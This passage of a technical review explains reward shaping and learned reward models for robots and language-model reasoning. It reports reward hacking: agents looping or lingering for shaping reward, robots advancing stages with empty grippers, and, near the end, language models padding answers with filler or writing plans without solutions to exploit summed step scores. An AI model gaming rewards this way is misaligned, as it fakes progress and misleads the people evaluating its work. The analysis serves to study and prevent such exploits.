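People often find it easier to say which actions they like than to assign a number to every state. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential while keeping the guarantee. Let A(s, a) be the advice, such as +1 for moving right. The program learns a potential Φ(s, a), which depends on the action as well as the state, by treating −A as a reward and estimating its long-run value. Once it has learned this,

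Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, where a′ is the next action. Rearranged, this gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

The shaping reward therefore ends up equal to the advice on average. This should raise doubts about the guarantee, because giving an agent bad advice directly as a reward can change the policy it learns.

The flaw is in how the agent chooses its actions. A potential that depends only on the state lowers the value of every action equally, but Φ(s, a) lowers some more than others, so the agent has to add the potential back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that adding back the initial potential was enough, so if learning started from Φ = 0 there was nothing to add. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this holds only for the first action of the process. At every later step, the agent has to add back the current potential, which is no longer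 zero.

They tested this in a grid of two squares by two, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ = 0.3 and advice that gave +1 for moving away from the goal. An agent next to the goal earns 1 by stepping into it. If it steps away and back forever, it earns

1 / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10

from the advice, so looping is slightly better. Agents using the 2015 method did not settle on the best route, and more exploration did not help. Agents that added back the current potential did find it.

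However, when the advice was good, corrected agents learned more slowly than agents that received no advice. Positive advice makes the potential more and more negative, so the amount the agent adds back is lower than the potential that shaped its earlier rewards. This discourages the actions that the advice recommends.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the task reward unchanged. Their agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice. It multiplies the advice values by a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0, adds them to the task values, and chooses the action with the highest total. Once the weight reaches 0, only the task reward guides the agent. In the small grid, the agent found the best route despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent in that grid, a larger grid and a pole-balancing task.

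These results slightly overstate how well the method works, because the team tuned how fast the advice faded. In the small grid, the best setting removed the advice after about 5 episodes when it was bad and after about 50 when it was good. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot tell in advance which setting to use.

### Deducting or correcting exploration bonuses

Many agents receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, such as new screens in Pokémon Red. The bonus usually depends on the agent's history, so the original theorem doesn't cover it. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) use generalized reward matching to take such bonuses back. The program can deduct the full discounted total on the last step of the episode, or each bonus earlier, for example ten steps after giving it.

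This method provably leaves the best policies unchanged if every episode ends and no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Most novelty bonuses meet the second condition, but a bonus for keeping many future options open does not.

Their main test was a staged task in which an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal worth 1. The bonus for the nth visit to a square was α/n, with a separate count for visits while holding the key. Delaying the goal by one step costs about 1 − γ. With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, this is 0.005, so an agent that has visited its square n times gains by waiting another step if

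0.005 < 0.025 / (n + 1)

which is true for the first three visits. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, waiting never pays. The average number of steps that trained agents took to finish an episode fits this calculation. In the versions with deductions below, the program also subtracted the average bonus from each payment.

| Bonus | γ = 0.99, α = 0.005 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | Did not learn the task |
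| Paid and kept | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end of the episode | 36.4 | 51.2 |
| Deducted after 10 steps | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| Deducted after 1 step | 36.9 | 37.5 |

The agents that kept their bonuses still reached the goal, so the lingering would not have shown up in their success rate. Forbes and colleagues report the spread across 16 parallel processes, not across repeated training runs, so the small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 62 and 38 steps is much more convincing.

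Unless the average bonus is subtracted, an agent receives small positive rewards throughout the episode and a large penalty at the end, so it may at first learn that finishing is bad. This resembles survival bias, except that the agent should eventually unlearn it. In the harder settings, agents whose bonuses were deducted at the end without this subtraction never learned the task.

Late deductions have a worse problem in long episodes. To cancel a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, the program has to deduct 1 / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that deducting the bonus at the end of the episode stopped agents from learning in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. These agents never scored a point. Agents with deductions after one step did score, but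 less than agents that kept the bonus.

Fading the bonus out did not work well either. The 2025 team reduced it to zero by the middle of training. Scores were good at first, but they fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The guarantee holds once the bonus is gone, but the agents in this game apparently still needed the bonus.

A proposed alternative corrects a bonus only when it would change the agent's choice. The agent keeps separate estimates of future game rewards and future bonuses. If an action is worse than the current policy by the game's own rewards but the bonus would make it look at least as good, the program lowers the bonus. If an action is at least as good but the bonus would make it look worse, the program raises the bonus. Bonuses can still encourage some actions over others, and the method doesn't require episodes to end.

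In exchange, the proof requires accurate value estimates and assumes that training settles only on stable policies, roughly those where no change to a single action would be clearly better. Value estimates are poor early in training, so the team also tried a version that phases the corrections in. It scored higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). This result is encouraging but covers only one game and one kind of bonus. The phased version also has the guarantee only once the corrections reach full strength.

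### Why the same best policy can be harder to learn

The potentials cancel in the total, but a learning algorithm has to work out which actions are good from rewards it receives one step at a time. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* (Wiewiora, 2003) analyzes agents that store a value for each state and action in a table. It shows that, given the same experience, an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose table starts at Φ instead of zero. A potential is therefore a first guess at the values, which saves time if it is good but takes time to correct if it is bad.

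Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the guess matters in their two mazes by comparing a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the shortest walkable path. The agent had no memory and saw only a patch of the maze, either 7×7 or 5×5 squares, but the program used the whole map to compute the potential. They did 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, ten for each combination of reward, maze and view, and fixed their main comparisons and tests beforehand. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, which is higher when agents learn sooner.

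| Maze and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

In the lava maze, unshaped agents mostly failed because they never found the opening. The shortest-path potential led agents to it, while the straight-line potential often pointed across the lava. In the wall maze, agents could find the opening without shaping, so shaping helped little, and with the smaller view, the straight-line potential clearly slowed learning.

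Setting the potential to zero at terminal states had the side effect of rewarding the agent for stepping into lava in the maze. Both potentials are negative until the agent reaches the goal, so any step that ends the episode removes the remaining negative potential. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, stepping into the lava earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Every episode that ends in lava or at the goal gets the same discounted shaping total, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent hasn't learned this yet. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, against 29% with the shortest path and 23% without shaping. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so it would be of little use on a physical robot if the number of crashes doubled during training.

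The shortest-path potential scored only 0.65 because three of its ten runs never learned, while the other seven learned well. The failed agents looped until time ran out. Their learning was incomplete, since the discounted return favoured reaching the goal throughout. Their behaviour still looks like lingering, and an episode that timed out did collect more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal, about 2.6 against 2.1. To test whether the small reward for standing still was responsible, the team raised the potential by 1, which turned that reward into a penalty. Two runs out of ten still failed in the same way, and the cause remains unknown.

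### Paying only for forward progress

A designer may hesitate to penalise a robot for losing progress, especially early in training when it drops things often. The obvious modification is to replace every negative change in potential with zero:

F = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

The rises and falls in potential are equal around any closed loop, so an agent that is rewarded for rises but not penalized for falls gains the total rise each time it completes the loop. An arm that keeps picking up the brick and dropping it is therefore rewarded as if it received a bonus every time it entered the stage, with no limit on the number of times.

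The one-sided bonus that kept all 20 of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents from learning was a clipped reward of this kind. Episodes that ran out of time yielded 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted shaping reward, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for the unclipped version. Reaching the goal was worth at most 1. Only 8% of the agents' early episodes in the lava maze ended in lava, fewer than without shaping. Someone monitoring only total reward and how often episodes ended in lava would have thought training was going well.

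A designer who does not want to penalize lost progress can reward the agent only when it exceeds its best progress so far in the episode. This limits the total reward for progress in the same way as a one-time bonus, and the agent likewise needs to observe its best progress so far. But this reward is not potential-based, so it can still change which route the agent prefers.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

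Since a wrong potential cannot change the best policy, a designer can get potentials from an unreliable source. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give a small vision-language model a one-line description of the goal and pairs of camera images from the agent's attempts, and ask it which image in each pair is closer to success. They fit a network to the answers, scale its output to lie between 0 and 0.9, and use this as the potential. The maximum is below the success reward of 1 so that an agent that finishes still receives a positive reward on the final step. As the network improves during training, the program recomputes the potentials of both states in every stored step.

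The model's answers were often wrong. The team checked them on 10,000 ordered pairs of images for each of seven simulated tasks, where always choosing the first image would be right 49.5% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 48% for opening a drawer to 75% for opening a microwave. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Some comparisons are also ambiguous. One image may show a door further open after the gripper has lost the handle, while the other shows a firm grip on a door that has barely moved.

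The agents still learned faster on average than agents with only the success reward, although the gain was slight in the two tasks with chance-level answers. Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the learned score directly to the success reward. This did about as well in two of the five tasks in the main comparison but interfered with learning a good policy in the other three. As with the upturned brick, an agent keeps the reward from a faulty score that is added directly, but that reward is later subtracted if the score is used as a potential. Each result averages only five training runs, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

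To isolate the effect of errors, the team replaced the model with a program that knew the right answer and gave it with a fixed probability. They trained 20 agents to open a door at each level of accuracy. Agents learned faster when the answers were more accurate, with clear gains from 60% upwards. When every answer was wrong, agents did worse than unshaped ones early on, because the potential drew them away from the goal, but they still learned the task and eventually overtook the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may make an agent explore more. This benefit may not carry over to longer tasks, where a misled agent might never reach the goal during training.

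All of this relied on a correct success reward. The simulator tracked the position of every object and gave a reward of 1 for each step in which the target object was in the right place. The vision-language model only had to help the agent find that reward, and its mistakes slowed training.

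## Reward models that learn the stages from robot data

With many reward models for robots, the robot receives the learned score directly as its reward at every step. If such a model confuses two stages, or scores a nearly finished task almost as highly as a finished one, the error changes which behaviour gets the most reward. Müller and Kudenko protected against this by using their model as a potential.

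### One classifier for each stage

In the method that Mu and colleagues published in 2024, the simulator still supplies the stage, and learning fills in the rewards between one stage and the next. The reward is

R = k + α·tanh(f_k)

where k is the number of the current stage, f_k is the output of a classifier for that stage, and α is 1/3. The tanh function keeps the classifier's contribution between −1/3 and 1/3, so a state in stage 1 earns at most 1.33 and a state in stage 2 at least 1.67. The ranges stay apart for any α below 1/2. With α = 0.6, a promising state in stage 1 could earn nearly 1.6 and a poor one in stage 2 little more than 1.4, so a robot could lose reward by moving on.

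To train the classifiers, the program sorts past attempts by the furthest stage they reached. The classifier for stage k learns to separate attempts that got beyond stage k from those that did not. Successful and failed attempts remain different however skilled the robot becomes, so the reward can be reused on new objects. GAIL's discriminator, by contrast, does no better than chance once the agent imitates the expert well, and its output is then useless for training another robot.

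The team tested this on three families of simulated tasks. They learned one reward from 74 objects that an arm had to pick up and hold still at a point in mid-air, then reused it on about 1,600 other objects. For turning a tap, they used 10 taps for learning and 50 for testing. For opening a cabinet door, they used 4 doors for learning and 6 for testing. New agents learned better with this reward than with the stage number alone. On the tap and pick-and-place tasks, they did about as well as agents with hand-written rewards.

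Two other learned rewards produced no success in any family. VICE-RAQ trains a classifier to separate successful states from all others and had already failed on the training objects. ORIL learns from a fixed set of recordings, so nothing corrects its reward when a new agent does something the recordings do not contain. Mu and colleagues think VICE-RAQ gave too little guidance far from success and that agents exploited flaws in ORIL. The published results are success rates, which cannot confirm that agents exploited those flaws.

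The number of stages mattered more than their exact boundaries. On pick-and-place, agents still learned when the team merged two of the three stages, though more slowly. With a single stage, new agents failed on the test objects, even though the agent trained alongside this reward had done well on the training objects. Judging the reward by that first agent would have missed the problem. Loosening the criterion for "object placed" from 2.5 cm to 10 cm made little difference to learning, because the criterion for final success stayed the same.

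### When a higher reward per step is not enough

Mu and colleagues say that their reward consistently encourages success because successful states earn the most. They do earn the most per step, but the return also depends on whether success ends the episode, as it did with the arm that held its brick. In a task with stages 0 to 2 followed by success, the formula gives up to 2.33 per step in stage 2 and 3 per step in a successful state.

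A more detailed progress score narrows the gap between nearly finished and finished. The reward in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* is

R = (k + p) / K

where k is the stage, counted from 0, p is the estimated progress within it, from 0 to 1, and K is the number of stages. Success earns 1. A robot that is 90% of the way through the last of four stages already earns 0.975.

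*SARM2* describes a score on a different scale, which rises from −1 at the start of the task to 0 at the end. The score is the negative of the share of the task's time that remains. The table compares the three scales at γ = 0.99, assuming that the robot earns the score at every step and can finish on its next step.

| Score | Just short of success, per step | On success, per step | Staying for ever | Finishing, if success ends the episode | Finishing, if the episode continues |
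|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, top of stage 2 | 2.33 | 3 | 233 | 3 | 300 |
| Stage and progress, last of four stages | 0.975 | 1 | 97.5 | 1 | 100 |
| Remaining time, 2.5% left | −0.025 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

On either positive scale, a robot earns more by staying just short of success if success ends the episode. If the episode continues, a skilled robot earns more by finishing, but an unskilled one may not. Suppose a failed attempt means 20 steps without reward before the robot is back where it was. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 39% on the first scale, or about 88% on the second. The finer score helps a robot reach the last stage but then gives it little reason to risk the last movement.

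Neither paper with a positive scale states whether success ended an episode, so the formulas do not show that the robots had a reason to linger. Many agents in both studies learned to finish, which would be surprising if success had cut off a positive reward they could have kept collecting.

Mu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8, much lower than usual. If success ends the episode, this makes staying in a stage less attractive, but staying still returns 11.7, compared with 3 for finishing. If the episode continues after success, the low discount factor can deter the robot from finishing. Suppose a robot at the top of stage 2's reward range can finish only by passing through states at the bottom of that range. At γ = 0.99, it should do so if this takes no more than 68 steps, but at γ = 0.8 the limit is 3 steps. An accurate classifier would not create such a dip in reward on the way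 to success, so this matters mainly when the classifier is wrong.

On the remaining-time scale, a robot loses reward by delaying, but it might then gain by ending the episode without completing the task. *SARM2* does not make clear whether the reward is the score itself or the change in it. The team assigned zero reward to stretches in which a robot was only making adjustments. This fits a reward based on the change better, since a score of zero would mean that the task was complete.

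*SARM*, the paper on the earlier version, specifies how episodes ended in one small test. An arm had to lift a cube into a marked region, and each evaluation episode ended on success or after 1,000 steps. The team reported the success rate and a discounted return, which counted 1 for every step with the cube at the required height. If the arm could hold the cube at that height outside the region, it could accumulate a return of nearly 200 at γ = 0.995, far more than by finishing promptly. The policies trained on the learned reward, and the team used this return only to evaluate them.

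### Recognising the stage from video

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) describes REDS, a reward model that learns from demonstration videos to recognise the current subtask in camera images. People or simulator code first label the subtask at each moment in the videos, and each subtask has a short description, such as "a robot arm picking up the white leg." While the robot is learning, REDS picks the description that best matches the latest images and computes a reward for that subtask.

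REDS learns a reward that follows the subtask number and also rises within each subtask. To compare its reward with the subtask number, the team used a distance called EPIC. In their version it depends on the correlation ρ between the two:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A perfect match gives a distance of 0, and no correlation gives about 0.71. In a furniture-assembly task, REDS scored 0.07, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99. Three other methods scored between 0.60 and 0.70, which corresponds to correlations from 0.28 down to almost zero. REDS had an advantage because it was trained to minimise this distance.

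Even a perfect EPIC score does not rule out lingering. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the correlation unchanged, but if an episode ends on success, the constant can determine whether the agent earns more by staying than by finishing. Kim and colleagues limited their simulated tasks to 250 steps and do not say whether success ended an episode sooner. In several of the tasks, the final subtask is to hold the object in place after it reaches its target. The finished task therefore counts as its own stage, which gives the robot a reason to finish as long as the episode continues.

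*SARM* addresses a different problem: how to measure progress when people work at different speeds. It gives each stage a fixed portion of the progress scale, equal to that stage's average share of the time in the demonstrations. For folding a T-shirt, the portions were 5% for grabbing it, 5% for moving it, 25% for flattening, 55% for folding and 10% for putting it away, so a fully flattened shirt always scores 0.35. If each frame were labelled by the share of time elapsed, the same shirt could score anything from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took.

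This score was mainly used to select which recorded actions a robot should imitate. The program compares the score before and after each group of 25 actions, which take just under a second. It gives full weight to groups that raise the score by more than 0.01 and none to groups that lower it. A group that leaves the score unchanged gets at most half weight. The robot therefore gains nothing by hovering in a high-scoring position. The method copies recorded actions and does not try to maximise the sum of the scores.

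*SARM2* replaces task-specific stages with 21 recurring movements. Knowing the current movement is not enough to determine how far a task has progressed, since a robot clearing a table may pick up ten plates. *SARM2* therefore uses a separate network to estimate the time remaining, and the predicted movement determines how that network combines its specialised parts. On ten tasks, the average squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.034 without the movement estimate and 0.026 when all movements shared one selection rule.

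### Errors at the boundary between stages

When a reward model scores progress by stage, briefly misclassifying the stage can raise the score more than a long stretch of real work. On the scale in *SARM*, a robot that has half flattened a T-shirt should score 0.225. The score is at least 0.35 if the model mistakes flattening for folding, and at least 0.90 if the model mistakes it for putting the shirt away.

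Such errors often occur in grasping. In simulation, Mu and colleagues could count an object as grasped when both fingers pressed on it with some force. In a camera image, the gripper may fill only a small part of the view, which makes a secure grip hard to recognise. Approximate training labels add to the problem. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* used a vision-language model to divide 30 expert videos per task into stages, and the team accepted that some boundaries would be inexact.

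Their remedy is a separate small network that estimates from the image whether the grasp is stable. The program does not let the stage advance beyond grasping until the network classifies the grasp as stable. In two simulated tasks, picking and placing an object and pushing a coffee cup, agents had lower success rates without this check. According to the paper, the reward moved to the next stage before the robot had a secure grip, and the robot often carried on to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. The team calls this "stage leakage."

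This is close to skipping as a learned behaviour, because an arm that can earn the carrying reward with an empty gripper has no need to grasp. However, the only measurements are success rates from four runs per task, with no count of empty-handed movements and no comparison of returns. Some objects could equally have been dropped because the arm had not yet learned to grip. The check also relies on images, so it may accept a pose that only looks like a grasp, as people did with the claw in front of the camera.

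REDS reduces false advances in another way. Before it picks the closest description, it adds a small bonus to the similarity scores of earlier subtasks. In the furniture task, which has six labelled subtasks, the first starts 0.25 ahead of the last on a scale from −1 to 1. This makes a robot less likely to earn a later subtask's reward by accident, but the robot may also have to wait for a reward it has earned. If the delay is long, the robot has less incentive to move on, because moving on looks no better than staying.

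Average accuracy can hide errors of this kind. The movement network in *SARM2* was right for 85% of frames across ten tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 98% for folding a T-shirt to 58% for putting away an umbrella, which involves pressing a catch, folding the canopy, rolling it and fastening a strap. A designer most needs to know about errors that raise the reward, and overall accuracy does not separate these from other errors.

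*SARM* describes a recording in which a robot flattened a T-shirt and nearly finished folding it, then crumpled it and put it in the corner where folded shirts belonged. ReWiND, a model that predicts progress without using stages, gave this "fake finish" a high score, while the stage-based model tracked the failure. The robot had not learned this ending by training on ReWiND's reward, so the recording shows an error that a robot could exploit, but not that any robot did.

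### Unfamiliar states

Demonstrations mostly show people making steady progress. A robot that is still learning drops things, pushes them out of reach and gets into positions that no demonstration shows. The reward model has to score these states too, and if it gives one a high score by mistake, the robot can exploit the error.

Kim and colleagues measured how the training data affects how well REDS recognizes subtasks. When they trained it only on expert videos, its precision was about 94% on new expert videos but only 71% on recordings of imperfect agents. They then trained agents with this reward model, added the agents' attempts to the data and trained the model again. Precision rose to 91% on imperfect attempts and fell slightly, to 93%, on expert videos. Agents also learned better with the second version.

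A program labels the added attempts using a rule that guards against skipping. If the images do not match a subtask's description well enough, the program marks that subtask as failed and assigns the rest of the attempt to it. For example, if an arm misses the handle and then makes the motion of opening a drawer, the program labels that motion as part of the handle subtask. When the team relaxed the matching threshold, more failures passed as successes and agents learned less well.

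An easier way to obtain examples of lost progress is to play part of a demonstration backwards. *SARM* adds up to four earlier frames in reverse order to the end of a training sequence, so the correct score falls as the work is undone. On 36 recordings of a robot, divided equally between successes, partial successes and failures, the model classified 35 correctly with the reversed frames and 30 without them. All the errors without them were on partial successes and failures. The reversed frames did not reduce the model's error on human demonstrations, which was 0.009 with them and 0.008 without, so a test on demonstrations alone would have suggested that they were unnecessary.

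*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* treats unfamiliar states as evidence against progress. One network learns to reconstruct sequences of familiar images, and when its error is too large, the program resets the agent to the first stage. A second check measures how far the current view is from the expert examples. As that distance grows, the progress score moves towards the score of the most similar expert moment, and the score becomes zero once the distance passes a fixed limit. Together, the two checks can reduce the reward to zero.

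This makes it harder for a robot to earn a high reward by wandering into strange positions, but it also penalises solutions the experts never used. Suppose a robot earns 0.7 per step by hovering over its target and can finish only by passing through unfamiliar positions that earn nothing. If success then earns 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, finishing is better if the unfamiliar part takes at most 35 steps. If success ends the episode, finishing is never better. The paper's ablations remove the stage classifier, the progress estimate and the grasp check, but not the reset, so they do not show how much the reset helps or how often it hinders the robot.

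*SARM2* compared its model with TOPReward and Robometer, two rewards built on large vision-language models, which train on far more varied data and so might be less likely to encounter unfamiliar situations. On recorded demonstrations, both rewards often rose close to their maximum early in the task, which would leave a robot trained on them little to gain by continuing. In a test of sorting 36 attempts at wiping a whiteboard into successes, partial successes and failures, TOPReward got 10 right, where guessing would get about 12. *SARM2*'s model got 30 right, but it had been trained on this task.

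### How far the robots got

Of these studies, the furniture experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to testing staged rewards on a long physical task. A robot had to pick up a tabletop, push it into a corner, pick up a table leg, insert it in a hole and screw it tight. The team first trained policies with each reward on 300 recorded demonstrations, then trained them further over 150 practice episodes. They measured the average number of subtasks completed per trial, over 20 trials.

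| Reward | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Mu and colleagues | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| REDS | 1.10 | 2.45 |

VIPER rewards a robot for behaviour to which a video-prediction model assigns high probability, without dividing the task into stages. Kim and colleagues argue that earlier methods give too much reward for picking up the leg and too little for inserting and tightening it. In their reward curves for a recorded assembly, VIPER gives lower rewards to later subtasks, which they say makes agents get stuck in earlier phases.

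The reward shown in the curves could cause lingering, but the trials do not show that it did. After practice, robots trained with VIPER completed 1.25 subtasks on average, so most stopped before the leg came into play. Overvaluing the leg cannot have held those robots back. A reward that fell after the first subtask might have, but the study did not measure how long robots stayed in each subtask. Even the robots trained with REDS stopped, on average, before picking up the leg. The team also found that REDS had trouble detecting small changes, such as a leg turning in its hole, so its own reward for tightening may be unreliable.

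The comparison also disadvantages the method of Mu and colleagues more than it appears to. Its classifiers are meant to keep learning from the robot's new attempts, but here they learned only from recordings, because training them on the robot would have been slow and possibly unsafe. A person had to identify the stages by hand for this method, whereas REDS inferred them. The result favours REDS for a robot without stage sensors, but is weaker evidence about which reward is better when the stage is known.

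*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* tested its stage reward and progress estimate separately and found that both contributed. Agents given only the stage reward learned later and less consistently on the two tasks tested, and fewer agents succeeded in the end when given only a progress estimate for the whole task. The full reward matched a hand-written one for pushing and pulling a cube, at about 95% success, but for picking one up it reached only 63%, compared with 96% for the hand-written reward. Of these tasks, only picking needs a secure grasp, which suggests that the visual check did not completely solve the problem. The paper used a physical robot only to record videos for the model to score. The reward rose steadily in successful recordings and stayed low in failures such as a dropped object, where two similarity-based rewards remained high.

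*SARM* trained robots to fold a T-shirt by imitating 200 hours of demonstrations of mixed quality. When the demonstrations were weighted by the stage-based score, the resulting policy folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. The policy trained without weights succeeded in 1 and 0 trials respectively, and the one trained with ReWiND's weights in 6 and 3. These results are good evidence that an accurate progress score helps to pick out useful demonstrations, but we can learn little from them about lingering, since the robot did not learn by maximising the score.

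*SARM2* does use its score for reinforcement learning. The robots began with a policy trained on demonstrations and the model's rewards. They then went through three rounds of practice, with a different source of reward for each group.

| Reward during practice | Folding flat shorts | Folding crumpled shorts | Wiping a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
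| Success only | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Robometer, adapted to the tasks | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| *SARM2* | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, particularly the fall from 4 to 2, but the last row has the best result on every task. The crumpled shorts remained difficult. According to the team, the reward model could not tell whether a crumpled garment was becoming flatter, so the reward stayed level or fluctuated during the first attempts to flatten it. Such a reward gives the robot no particular reason to take the right steps, so its failures there may reflect incomplete learning rather than a preference for staying in that stage.

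Progress scores can reward undesirable behaviour that still advances the task. While wiping the whiteboard, the starting policy sometimes held the stand by its lower bar, so the board tilted with each stroke. The board still became cleaner, so a progress score would have rewarded this. The team labelled these stretches as adjustments with zero reward when they adapted the model to about 100 recorded attempts, which took two to three hours. They report that the robot no longer used the unstable grip after practice. The grip was not defined as a stage of the task, so a correct stage classifier would not have detected it.

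### Preferences between clips from different stages

Christiano and colleagues taught a reward model by having people choose between short clips. Long tasks complicate this choice because the clips may show different stages, such as a robot approaching a window and a robot opening it. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of clips from an expert policy in a window-opening task and asked which did more to achieve the goal. People tended to choose the later clip, although the robot was performing expertly in both.

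A reward model fitted to such answers learns to give more reward per step in later stages. This recreates the per-step stage reward even though no one wrote it, so an agent may again earn more by staying in a stage than by finishing the task. The answers also contain little information about how to approach the window well, because they depend mostly on the stage.

Luan and colleagues therefore give priority to pairs from the same stage. Their program does not need labelled stages, because it learns how easily the current policy gets from one state to another and treats states within easy reach as part of the same stage. It updates this estimate as the policy improves. They also prove that, in the worst case, finding the best policy takes many more answers when people compare clips across stages. If there are n stages with m actions each and people's preference for later stages always decides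 the comparison, the number of extra answers grows as n²·m·log m.

The proof uses a simplified task in which every action takes the agent to the next stage. The agent cannot linger, so it only needs to know which action is best within each stage. A physical robot can stay in a stage, so the level of reward in one stage relative to another also matters. Comparing two clips from the same stage cannot determine these relative levels. If the clips have equal length, adding 5 to every reward in that stage raises both totals by the same amount and leaves the predicted preference unchanged, but it could make staying in the stage worth more than finishing. Determining the relative levels requires some comparisons between stages or a separate success reward.

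## Step rewards for language-model reasoning

Language models can linger too. If a model solves a mathematics problem in written steps and every step earns a reward, it can earn more by writing more steps. Unlike the robot arm, it also controls where one step ends and the next begins.

### How a process reward model scores a step

The simplest reward for a written solution is an outcome reward, such as 1 if the final answer matches a known one and 0 otherwise. An outcome reward does not show which step went wrong, and it works only for problems with known answers. It also lets a model skip the reasoning when the answer is easy to guess. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied models that compare two responses, write a critique and then name the better one, so a guess is right half the time. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 44%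 of the correct choices came with a flawed critique, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 26%. In mathematics, where there are many possible answers, flawed reasoning rarely led to a correct answer.

A process reward model scores each step of a response. A program splits the response into steps, usually at blank lines, and the model scores the newest step given the problem and the text so far. It is trained on steps labelled correct or incorrect. PRM800K, the best-known dataset, contains 800,000 such labels from human annotators but covers only 12,000 problems. A cheaper way to label a step is to generate many continuations from it and count how many reach the right answer. Most process reward models output a number for each step, but generative ones write an assessment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution.

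### Sum, average and minimum

Suppose a correct solution has five steps that each score 0.9. A second response has fifty filler steps that restate the problem or announce what comes next, and each scores 0.6. A third response is just "Thank you", which the reward model wrongly scores 0.95. The table shows what each response earns under four ways of combining the scores.

| Combination | Correct solution | Fifty filler steps | "Thank you" |
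|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 30 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.59 | Almost 0 | 0.95 |

Under the sum, eight steps of filler are enough to earn more than the correct solution. The sum works like the per-step stage reward, with the maximum response length in place of the time limit. Discounting later steps would not help much. At γ = 0.99, the filler would still earn about 23.7 and the correct solution about 4.4.

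The average and the minimum both rank the correct solution above the filler, but they differ in how much a mistake lowers the score. If one of the five steps is wrong and scores 0.1, the average is 0.74 and the minimum is 0.1. Adding twenty trivial but correct steps at 0.9 raises the average to 0.87 and leaves the minimum at 0.1. None of the four rules corrects the "Thank you" case, because the error there is in the score itself.

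### Giving credit for the worst step

When people use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they commonly rank each solution by its lowest step score. Reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the sum is the main cause of reward hacking with these models, and propose a method called PURE that trains on the minimum. If w is the lowest-scoring of n steps, the return credited to step t is

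G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w

G_t = 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing, because they do not affect the minimum. In practice, the program approximates this by reweighting the scores and then adding them up as usual:

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

The temperature T controls how much extra weight low scores get. With T = 0.1, as in the main experiments, and scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, more than 99% of the weight goes to the 0.2. The weights add up to 1, so the total lies between the lowest and highest scores however many steps there are. A small incentive to pad remains, because adding 100 steps that score 0.9 would raise the total from about 0.20 to 0.26.

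A nine-step answer from the training data shows the problem with summing step scores. The first three steps set out an approach, and the other six carried it out with mistakes. The scores were 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32, totaling 2.54. If the model had stopped after the fourth step, the total would have been 3.61. The sum gives the three planning steps positive returns and every later step a negative one, so training makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Minimum-based credit gives all nine steps negative returns, with the most negative at the fifth step, where the first mistake occurs.

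Cheng and colleagues saw models start producing plans without solutions. In one case, the model wrote seven steps, each with its own heading, about which trigonometric identities to use, but never put in the numbers. It lingered in the planning stage because planning scored well and calculating risked a mistake.

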